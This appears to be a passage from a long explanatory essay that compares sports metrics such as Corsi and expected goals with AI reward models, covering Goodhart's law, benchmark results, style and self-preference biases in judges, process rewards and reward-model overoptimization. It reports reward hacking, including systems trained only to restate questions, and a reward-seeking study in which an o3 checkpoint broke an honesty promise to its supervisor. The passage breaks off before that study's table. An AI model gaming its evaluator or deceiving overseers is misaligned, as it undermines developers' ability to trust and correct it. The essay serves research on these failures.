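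This matters for a test on a single season. With 30 teams, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation would fall short of that by chance in fewer than one season in a hundred in the first league, and in about three seasons out of ten in the second. Sports Illustrated based its finding on teams that had played only 51 to 56 games, and its analysts acknowledged that the sample might be too small.

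They also found that an extra percentage point of Corsi share went with fewer extra points in the standings than before. Bunching can lower this slope because a Corsi share recorded over two-thirds of a season partly reflects luck. If Corsi measured strength perfectly, bunching would make the slope harder to estimate but wouldn't change it. Suppose the spread of this luck is half the original spread of strength, and let S be the spread of strength as a fraction of the original. The measured slope is then S² / (S² + 0.25) of its true value, so it falls from 0.8 of the true value to 0.5 when the spread of strength halves.

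The analysts also noted that the distribution of Corsi shares had become lopsided, with a median of 50.7%. They thought this looked like a league in which most teams were optimising the statistic and beating the few that weren't. One terrible team can have the same effect, because every shot attempt for one team is an attempt against another. Shares therefore average about 50%, and one team's very low share pushes the others up. The analysts themselves pointed out that Buffalo was that bad in 2014–15.

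A later criticism of Corsi shows how easy it is to misjudge results in a league whose teams are closely matched. The Hockey Writers' *The Future of Hockey Analytics* objects that only two of the top ten teams by Corsi in 2016–17 were also in the top ten for scoring, and that only three got past the first round of the playoffs. But seven of the ten reached the playoffs, compared with about five expected by chance, which is roughly what a useful but noisy measure would produce.

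The teams could have bunched together for several reasons. Weak clubs may have copied strong ones, which would count as learning. The league has long pursued parity between its clubs, which could narrow the gaps even without Corsi. Clubs may also have told players to shoot more often from poor positions. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the debate shifted to what players were doing on the ice.

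#### Did players pad their Corsi?

In November 2016 USA Today reported that some players were shooting from anywhere to raise their Corsi before contract talks. Russian Machine Never Breaks' *No, players cannot ‘game’ Corsi* quotes Barry Trotz, then coach of the Washington Capitals, complaining about the statistic. When an opponent makes a poor play at centre ice and throws the puck at the net, he said, all five Washington skaters receive a minus, even though the shot creates no danger and Washington gets the puck back.

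Trotz is right about how shot attempts are counted, but according to the article, the attempts that follow count too. A shot from far out usually gives the puck to the opponents, who then make attempts of their own. If a player shoots from his own half and misses, play restarts with a face-off near his own goal.

This is a good reason to doubt that the trick would work for long, but it isn't conclusive. The shot immediately adds one attempt, so the trick fails only if losing the puck, rather than keeping it, worsens the balance of later attempts by at least one. The article gives no data on whether it does.

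The Hockey Writers' *No, NHL Players Aren’t Manipulating Advanced Stats* used ten seasons of figures to examine whether players were padding their Corsi. If padding had been widespread, players should have taken more shot attempts themselves, and a smaller share of those attempts should have reached the net. The number of attempts stayed fairly constant, apart from two unusual seasons, and so did the share that reached the net. Average Corsi per game rose slightly, which seemed to support the accusation, but a player's Corsi also includes attempts by teammates.

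League averages can't rule out a few offenders. If one player in 20 took an extra attempt per game, the average would rise by 0.05, too little to see on a graph. The article suggests looking at players in the last year of a contract, the group the heave study found most reluctant to shoot, but doesn't examine them itself.

In January 2021 the Chicago defenceman Duncan Keith took five shots in one game and ten in the next, after never taking more than three in a game that season. Asked about it on February 1, he joked, "Getting the Corsi up, so you guys think I'm good," then explained seriously that the power play had been struggling and needed shots. As the Chicago Sun-Times (2021) explains, Corsi normally counts play at even strength, so shots on the power play would not have helped his rating. The newspaper thought players had a plausible motive to manipulate their Corsi, since clubs and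 agents bring up such statistics in contract negotiations, but it knew of no documented case of a player doing so.

Many players may not have been following their Corsi numbers. When TSN asked 18 of them in September 2017 whether they knew their Corsi percentage from the previous season, none said they did. The poll was informal, and a player who was trying to inflate his percentage would be unlikely to admit knowing it. Still, it would be difficult for players to manipulate the statistic without checking it.

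Partnow raised a similar worry about teams, suggesting that Edmonton had played to the metric in 2014–15, taking many shot attempts but scoring less than the model predicted. TSN replied that hockey gives teams little reason to do this. A long shot in basketball earns an extra point, but a hockey goal from 30 feet counts the same as one from ten, so a coach who wants to win has good reason to seek closer shots. TSN cited the Los Angeles Kings, who since 2011 had taken 3,548 more shot attempts than their opponents, had 1,216 more scoring chances, and won two championships, all without exceptional shooters or goaltending. The Kings' record shows that a team can have a high Corsi without playing to the metric. It doesn't explain Edmonton's season, though a single disappointing season needs no special explanation.

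Players may have padded their ratings, since their incentives differ from their coaches'. But the available figures show no sign that this was common, and the bunching of teams is enough to explain the weaker correlation.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several processes, so people arguing about Corsi can misunderstand each other if one means luck and another means cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four of these processes. In each, someone (in sport, usually a club) wants to achieve a goal G but can only select or reward according to a measure M.

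| Variant | Why M stops tracking G | Example in sport | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high M is partly luck | Signing a striker after one season of high GAX | Measured repeatedly |
| Extremal | M moves into a range where the old relationship does not hold | Raising the share of threes far above its old level | Measured, but small and disputed |
| Causal | The club's own intervention breaks the link between M and G | Ordering players to shoot more, or only from certain spots | A few teams' seasons |
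| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit M | Holding the ball to avoid a missed heave; padding Corsi | Strong for heaves, anecdotal for Corsi |

The regressional variant follows from M = G + noise. The player with the highest M probably has a high G, but also good luck. If GAX has a correlation of 0.12 from one season to the next, a striker who was five goals above expectation should be about 0.6 above it next year. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic variant, because no imperfect measure can avoid it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it isn't really Goodhart's law. The objection has some merit, since the luck was in the numbers before anyone acted on them and the relationship between M and G has not broken down, but a club can still overpay for the striker.

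In the extremal variant, a relationship that was accurate in the range where people observed it fails outside that range. The NBA's value for a three came from seasons in which teams took half as many. As threes became a larger share of shots, their returns shrank gradually and scoring kept rising, so this is diminishing returns more than collapse. Baumer and colleagues describe a milder, undisputed case in baseball, where the value of a walk depends on the era because a player on base is more likely to score when home runs are common. A value function fitted to one style of play needs refitting when the style changes, whatever caused the change.

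The causal variant best describes Partnow's argument. Shot attempts correlate with winning partly because a team that controls the puck shoots more and scores more. A coach who orders extra shots raises the attempts without improving control of the puck. Houston, Edmonton and the Montreal Canadiens may all be examples. Montreal won its first nine games of 2015–16, then kept outshooting opponents while losing. None of the three is convincing, because injuries (Montreal had lost its goaltender, Carey Price), weak shooters and luck could explain the same seasons.

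English soccer's old enthusiasm for long passes was a different mistake, though it looks similar. Analysts noticed that most goals came after three passes or fewer and concluded that teams should play direct. Suppose 900 short possessions produce nine goals and 100 long ones produce two. Short possessions account for nine of the eleven goals, but each is half as likely as a long possession to lead to one. The share of goals from short possessions had never supported the advice, so this was not a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops working once people optimize for it.

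Adversarial cases require someone with his own goal, and the clearest ones in sport involve simple counts. Davies (2023) quotes two from Rory Smith's book *Expected Goals*. Manchester City's players noticed Pablo Zabaleta sprinting across the pitch during lulls in play, which raised his distance covered and his number of sprints. Tal Ben Haim, a defender at Bolton and Chelsea, had a reputation for swapping short passes with his defensive partner to improve his completion rate. Both are anecdotes, and only the heaves have a proper before-and-after comparison.

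An action-value rating would give no credit for Zabaleta's sprints, but it might reward Ben Haim's passes if it ignored negative values. There is no documented case of a player exchanging passes to raise a model-based rating. Such a player would be hard to detect, because a footballer who passes sideways to improve his numbers looks exactly like one who is being careful.

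## Reward models tested on fixed data

An expected-goals (xG) model can overrate or underrate a shot even if the player who took it knew nothing about xG. Reward models also make mistakes on answers that no AI system wrote to get a high score. To find these mistakes, researchers use the reward model to score a fixed set of answers, then compare the scores with people's choices or with known facts.

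### Learning from pairs of answers

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, known as its *base model*. Developers adapt it to output a single number and train it on pairs of answers, each with a label for the one that a person, or sometimes another model, chose. Training lowers the average *Bradley–Terry loss*:

loss = log(1 + e^(score of rejected answer − score of chosen answer))

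Suppose a person chose a short, correct explanation of vaccines over a longer one with a mistake in it. With invented scores, training might change the model like this:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Probability given to the person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| After | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Adding 5 to a reward model's scores for both answers would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.0 means nothing by itself, whereas an xG of 0.3 predicts that about 30% of such shots will be goals, which can be checked. A preference label is also less reliable than a goal, because it records only what somebody preferred. If people tend to choose the worse answer, a reward model can fit their labels perfectly and still be wrong. Hockey models had a similar problem when they were trained on shots that arena scorers had recorded in the wrong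 place.

The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the right answer the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models and judge models on 1,865 requests in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most requests came with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

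### Training data and base models

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two collections of preferences. One collection helped more with safety and spotting off-topic answers, and the other with factual accuracy. Training on both gave the best average for every base model. In mathematics, the base model mattered more than the data, and reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better than those built on Llama models ten times as large.

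Reward models and xG models both reproduce the patterns in their training samples, so a reward model's scores change with its data just as xG changes when analysts train on different players' shots. The effect of the base model has no close equivalent in sport, where analysts usually fit an xG model from scratch.

The base model also influences which values a reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten public reward models score possible replies to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

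The public models differed in other ways too, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both groups after that much training. The test used only single words, so it doesn't show how often a base model's leanings would change the ranking of two full answers.

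Mahmudlu and colleagues' soccer model similarly pulls a player's estimated skill towards the average until he has taken many shots. In both cases the starting point matters less as data accumulate. But the soccer analysts chose theirs deliberately, whereas a base model's starting point comes from text that nobody selected for grading answers.

### Over-represented sources

Strong finishers distort xG because they take more of the shots it learns from. Someone who labels many pairs could distort a reward model in the same way. Suppose ten people compare long answers with short ones. One labels 120 pairs and chooses the longer answer 80% of the time. The other nine label 20 pairs each and choose the longer one half the time.

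| | Longer answer chosen | Score advantage the model learns for length |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair counts equally | 62% | 0.49 |
| Each person counts equally | 53% | 0.12 |

One busy labeller has made the advantage four times as large. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten shooters if the model has no information about who labelled each pair. A search found no study that varies how many pairs each person or source supplies and measures the effect on a reward model, so how much this matters in practice is unknown. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that developers publish little about who labels most preference data, so existing models would also be hard to check.

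The closest experiment concerns AI agents that shop for users. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that training on preferences can make an agent favour a shop if that shop's name keeps appearing with the preferred answer. Three models initially favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress when the products met the request equally well. After training that reversed the association, they chose Amazon only 17.7% to 25.3% of the time. Here the distortion comes from how often a source's answer is preferred, so a source that appears in every pair but is preferred in only half of them gains no advantage under the Bradley–Terry loss.

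### Length, style and the grader's own phrasing

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested the effect of style by changing one feature of an answer at a time. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering to the user or vaguer, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three judge models.

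The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. When one answer was a list, they chose it 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people usually preferred the list too. The judge models chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. With 100 pairs per feature, a single model's rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so small differences between features could be due to chance.

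Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models may therefore have turned a slight tendency in the labels into a strong one.

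Further training on pairs whose rejected answer had the unwanted feature lowered the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose slightly for lists and flattery. This shows that training data can change these tendencies, but it doesn't show that the original imbalance caused all of them.

Length is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people tend to choose longer answers. It also cites work on two corrections that weakened the link between length and score. Both corrections made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on requests where people wanted the longer answer.

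The same mechanism appeared in the example of Clark and Davies, the two forwards whose xG came from a model without data on passes. That model gave Clark credit for his teammates' passing. Similarly, a reward model that cannot easily tell whether an answer is thorough gives longer answers credit for thoroughness. Sports analysts can add the missing passes to their data, but nobody has a direct measurement of thoroughness to add.

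#### Do judges favour their own answers?

Judge models may also favour their own text. Simply comparing scores can't establish this, since a good model may deserve higher scores from every judge, including itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring self-preference as how much more often a judge picks its own wrong answer than an equally poor one from a similar model.

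Careful studies disagree about how much self-preference remains. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found significant self-preference at first, but none after excluding two judges that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had judges grade answers against written criteria and used a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. For the answers whose wording the judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. Familiar phrasing therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference in programming.

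Shared mistakes are another possible cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. If a judge would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. An NBA scorekeeper's generosity to the home team has a similar result but a different cause, because the scorekeeper can see that a pass is doubtful and still call it an assist, while a judge model may be unable to recognise the error.

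### How often evaluators disagree

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten public reward models by scoring every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to a question about the greatest thing ever. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. Christian and colleagues later reported that the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how much the rankings differed. The models also overvalued common words, a frequency effect that concerns words rather than the people who supplied the preferences.

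Reward models with the same base model, data and settings can give different scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten such models and found that they gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this variation may be harmless, because adding the same amount to all of a model's scores doesn't change how it ranks answers.

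When several judge models vote, their agreement can look like stronger evidence than it is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked five small public models to choose between answers from RewardBench 2, using two styles of prompt for each, which gave ten judges. On 1,133 pairs, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' errors also had an average correlation of 0.206. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

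effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as similar between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Adding weaker models brought more independent information, but a majority vote of a mixed group of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

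Ignoring errors that judges share can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs from one area of the benchmark and tested whether the judges' votes significantly favoured the better answers. In 28% of the samples, the result was significant only if the test treated every vote as independent.

Some judges do agree closely. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), three strong judges agreed with each other about 95% of the time and with people 92.5% to 94.5% of the time. The small judges in Hossain and colleagues' main test were only about 63% accurate on the pairs used to compare them with the strong ones, so they could disagree much more often. Agreement also depends on the answers being judged. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and judges follow human ratings less closely when the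 answers are similar in quality or when people disagree.

The problem with shared errors is the same in sport, where two soccer ratings can agree because both use the same faulty xG model.

### Does a good benchmark score predict good results?

Developers can use a reward model without training anything through *best-of-N sampling*, which means generating several answers to a request and keeping the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tried it with 113 reward models, choosing among 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, programming and other skills. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.

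The benchmark was much less informative about the results of training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. The language model's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to around 60. Results were much worse when the reward model had a different base model from the language model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of requests. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely helped.

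A value function fitted to ordinary soccer has a similar weakness when a team plays in an unusual style, because its data contains few comparable situations. Unfamiliar answers may likewise explain the poor training results, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker relationship. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, repeating every run three times. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4 for every language model, and sometimes negative. They had no direct measure of quality, so they used another reward model to estimate it. The results were similar when they used a GPT judge instead.

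Shang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why a reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of training results. Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some mistakes hardly affect training. Suppose a system's answers score 0.5 on average, and the reward model wrongly scores one bad answer 0.2 and a slightly better one 0.1. Training discourages both, so their order hardly matters. The same mistake between answers scored 0.8 and 0.9 could steer the system towards the worse one. Shang and colleagues revised the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes among low-scoring answers. The revised measure usually predicted the results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

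Other benchmarks have not predicted training results any better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes, found that its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with training results. Both correlations are based on only six models, so they are very imprecise. For now, a developer can use RewardBench 2 to rule out poor reward models, but has to try the remaining ones in training.

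### Process reward models

Most reward models score only the finished answer. For a long mathematical solution, that score doesn't show which step went wrong, just as the final score of a match doesn't show which pass led to a goal. A process reward model scores every step.

The original method relied on people to label the steps of mathematical solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* released a collection of these labels, called PRM800K, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A model trained on such labels learns to judge whether each step is correct. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a version that writes "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, then gives a verdict on the final answer. Another version explains its reasoning before each verdict.

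Human labels of whether each step is correct are closer to a coach grading passes on video than to an action-value rating, because a correct step can be useless, such as one that restates the question, and a mistaken one can lead to a helpful idea. Human labels are also expensive, so later researchers estimated a step's value automatically by having a language model finish the solution many times from the same point and counting how often it reached the right answer. If 6 of 20 attempts succeeded, the value at that point was 0.30.

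A developer can restart a language model from exactly the same words as many times as the budget allows. A match continues only once from each pass, so VAEP has to estimate the chance of a goal by combining thousands of roughly similar situations.

#### Scoring the change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a step's reward should be the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself:

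progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

In their example, one step lowers the chance by 0.05 and another, in a different partial solution, raises it by 0.20. The starting values here are invented:

| | Chance before | Chance after | Progress | Chance after + progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Solution B | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.60 |

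A search that keeps the solution with the highest chance of success would continue with A, even though its last step did harm. Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of the progress to that chance, which favours B here. Like the credit for a pass in VAEP, progress is an action value, so a step gets no credit for the good position it started from.

Rewarding the change in the chance of success also prevents an obvious form of gaming. If each step instead earns the full chance of success, a model in a promising position gets a high reward every time it restates the question. When the reward was a very capable model's chance of success, training did produce systems that only rephrased the question. A restatement earns nothing when the reward is the change, because the chance stays the same. The soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball exploited the same flaw.

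A language model that writes the whole solution gets both the gains and the losses, so unlike a footballer exchanging pointless passes, it has no teammate to take credit from.

#### Who finishes the solution?

The chance of success from each step depends on the model that finishes the solution, which Setlur and colleagues call the *prover*. Measuring progress by the system's own chance of success adds nothing to training beyond rewarding the final answer. A very strong prover is little better, because it can recover from almost any step.

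Suppose a step raises a system's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. A prover that makes several attempts with the same system, and succeeds if any of them is right, measures the step differently:

| Attempts by the prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The good step stands out most clearly with four attempts. Setlur and colleagues also found that four attempts worked better than two or 32 when they used progress to guide a search. A weaker model could be a useful prover for a stronger one. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from acting as its own prover.

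The value of a pass also depends on who receives it. If a value function assumed that every receiver was LeBron James, it would give less credit to a pass that made an easy shot even easier, because he would often have scored anyway. Cervone and colleagues had to choose which receiver to assume when they defined an average player for EPV-Added.

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with three sizes of Gemma. Step-by-step search with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking the one that an outcome-only reward model scored highest, and it needed between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation to match that method. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome-only models by only 1% or 2%. This comparison changes both the scores and the type of search, so it doesn't isolate the effect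 of progress scores. But progress scores also beat a step-by-step search that used only the chance of success, which is better evidence for the central idea.

#### Later work

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a later method that derives step rewards from final-answer labels alone and keeps updating the reward model on the system's new attempts. These updates reduce the risk that the reward model becomes outdated as the system changes, much as refitting a value function helps when a league's style of play shifts.

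*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process scores can reward fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer. Its method, PROGRS, separates right solutions from wrong ones and removes the general inflation from the wrong ones' scores. It then uses the scores only to compare solutions, and gives less weight to unstable scores. The method improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. In line with Setlur and colleagues' argument, the process scores worked better as relative measures than as targets.

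PROGRS requires a record of which final answers are right. Mathematics can provide one, and soccer has an equivalent, since every possession either ends in a goal or doesn't. There may be no such record for advice or an essay, and if a developer uses another learned evaluator to supply one, that evaluator's errors will affect the step scores.

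## Experiments that train AI systems against a learned score

Tests on fixed answers can reveal a reward model's mistakes, but not what happens when a developer trains a system to earn high scores. To find that out, researchers have to raise the optimisation pressure by known amounts and measure its effect on real quality. They can do this by training copies of a model against the same score for different lengths of time, then comparing each copy's score with a better measure of quality. A sports league can't run this kind of experiment because it can't replay twenty seasons without analytics.

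### Selection on a noisy score

The simplest way to apply pressure is to pick the highest-scoring option from a set. A club does this when it signs the top-rated striker, and a developer does it with best-of-N sampling. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error that averages zero, and both follow bell curves. Then

expected quality = average quality + r × (score − average score)

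r = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this result. If quality and error have equal variance, r is one half, so half of the apparent gain is real. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the top-scoring option looks like this on average:

| Options to choose from | Score of the top option | Its true quality |
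|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The figures are the same for a club choosing among 100 strikers and a developer choosing among 100 answers. Only about a tenth of a striker's goals above expectation (GAX) over one season is real.

With this kind of noise, the top-scoring option is always overrated, but its true quality still rises with the number of options, so the noise doesn't make the score harmful. If true quality falls while the score rises, the errors must be distributed differently or something else must be wrong.

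Rare but very large errors can cause such a fall. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but contains something that makes the reward model score it above every good answer. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers will pick a worthless one 0.16% of the time. With 1,000 answers the figure is about 10%, and with 60,000 it is 99.8%. A club never has 60,000 strikers to choose from, so it is much less likely to encounter a flaw this rare.

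### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how real quality changes as optimization against a learned score increases. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called it the "gold" model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies for the gold model.

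They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and also recorded the gold model's scores.

To measure how far the system had moved, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the optimised system is than the original to produce the answers it now gives. The unit is the nat. At 1 nat the answers are typically 2.7 times as likely as before, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times. Best-of-n sampling has an exact formula:

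KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold model's scores:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

A large α means that quality improves quickly at first, and a large β means that the improvement soon slows and then reverses. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks when d is α/(2β). The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the proxy's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d:

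| Answers per request | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy score | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

A developer who went from 147 answers to 60,000, about 400 times as many, would lose a third of the improvement. The proxy's score would not show this loss, because it rises with each row of the table.

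Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a close fit to data they already had. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxies' own scores. The curve for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the starting point, where it would be infinitely steep.

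#### What delayed the fall

Larger proxies withstood more optimization, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

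Reinforcement learning changed the language model much more than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how strongly the two methods optimize. The methods look more similar when compared by the proxy's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in quality.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the system moves away from where it started. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

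They also calculated what would happen if a developer collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model k times during training. Under their assumptions, the gold score rises by β × d × log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. They did not test this experimentally.

#### Why quality fell

Ordinary noise can't explain a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy had learned from, which is known as the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. NBA teams also went well beyond the number of three-pointers they used to take, but the league's scoring kept rising.

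They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on the test comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size or training data, and found weak evidence for this. But Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy barely predicted how much a language model improved in training, which makes such a rule harder to rely on.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a learned evaluator. The fitted curves describe how a small reward model departs from a large one, so they would not show a flaw that both share. Gao and colleagues thought that the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

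#### A revised formula

Gao and colleagues described the effect of a proxy's size more neatly than the effect of its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula that includes both the amount of optimization pressure and the number of comparisons. They derive an upper limit on performance and prove that a suitable procedure can reach it. In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data, and the proxies were built from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It worked for best-of-N sampling and for policy tilting, which directly raises the probability of high-scoring answers.

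This supports the original finding with a much larger gold model. It also shows that a developer needs to know how much data a reward model learned from before deciding how hard to optimise against it. But a model again replaced human judgement, so the close fit doesn't show how soon people would notice the answers getting worse.

### Exploiting an error and aiming at the score

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of several answers and leaves the language model unchanged. The chosen answers can still exploit the reward model's errors, because selection favours answers that the reward model overrates. The system doesn't need to represent the evaluator for this to happen. The soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball didn't need to represent an evaluator either; it only needed a reward for touching the ball.

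Such errors often come from the way people write rewards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Corsi is an example from hockey. It counts shot attempts, which are valuable only because they lead to goals.

A more capable system might instead work out what the evaluator checks and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking system behaves identically to one that aims for what the developer wants whenever the evaluator rewards that. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the information a model had about its grader and measured whether the model's behaviour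 changed too.

#### Two copies with opposite information

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that gives higher scores to behaviour A and a company leadership or user community that prefers B. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure of reward-seeking is then

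gap = rate of A when the grader favours A − rate of A when the grader favours B

The documents never showed an AI system doing either, so the model couldn't copy an example. Putting the same information in the request would have been easier, but models can recognise such a request as a test.

In early trials by Højmark and colleagues, a model that learned only that the grader favoured a certain coding style could conclude that users favoured it too, and adopt it to help them. The researchers therefore used documents in which the grader and someone else have opposite preferences, which rules out this innocent explanation.

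They tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, one each. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. Simulating footballers with known skill checks a player rating in the same way.

They then turned to *checkpoints*, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did so:

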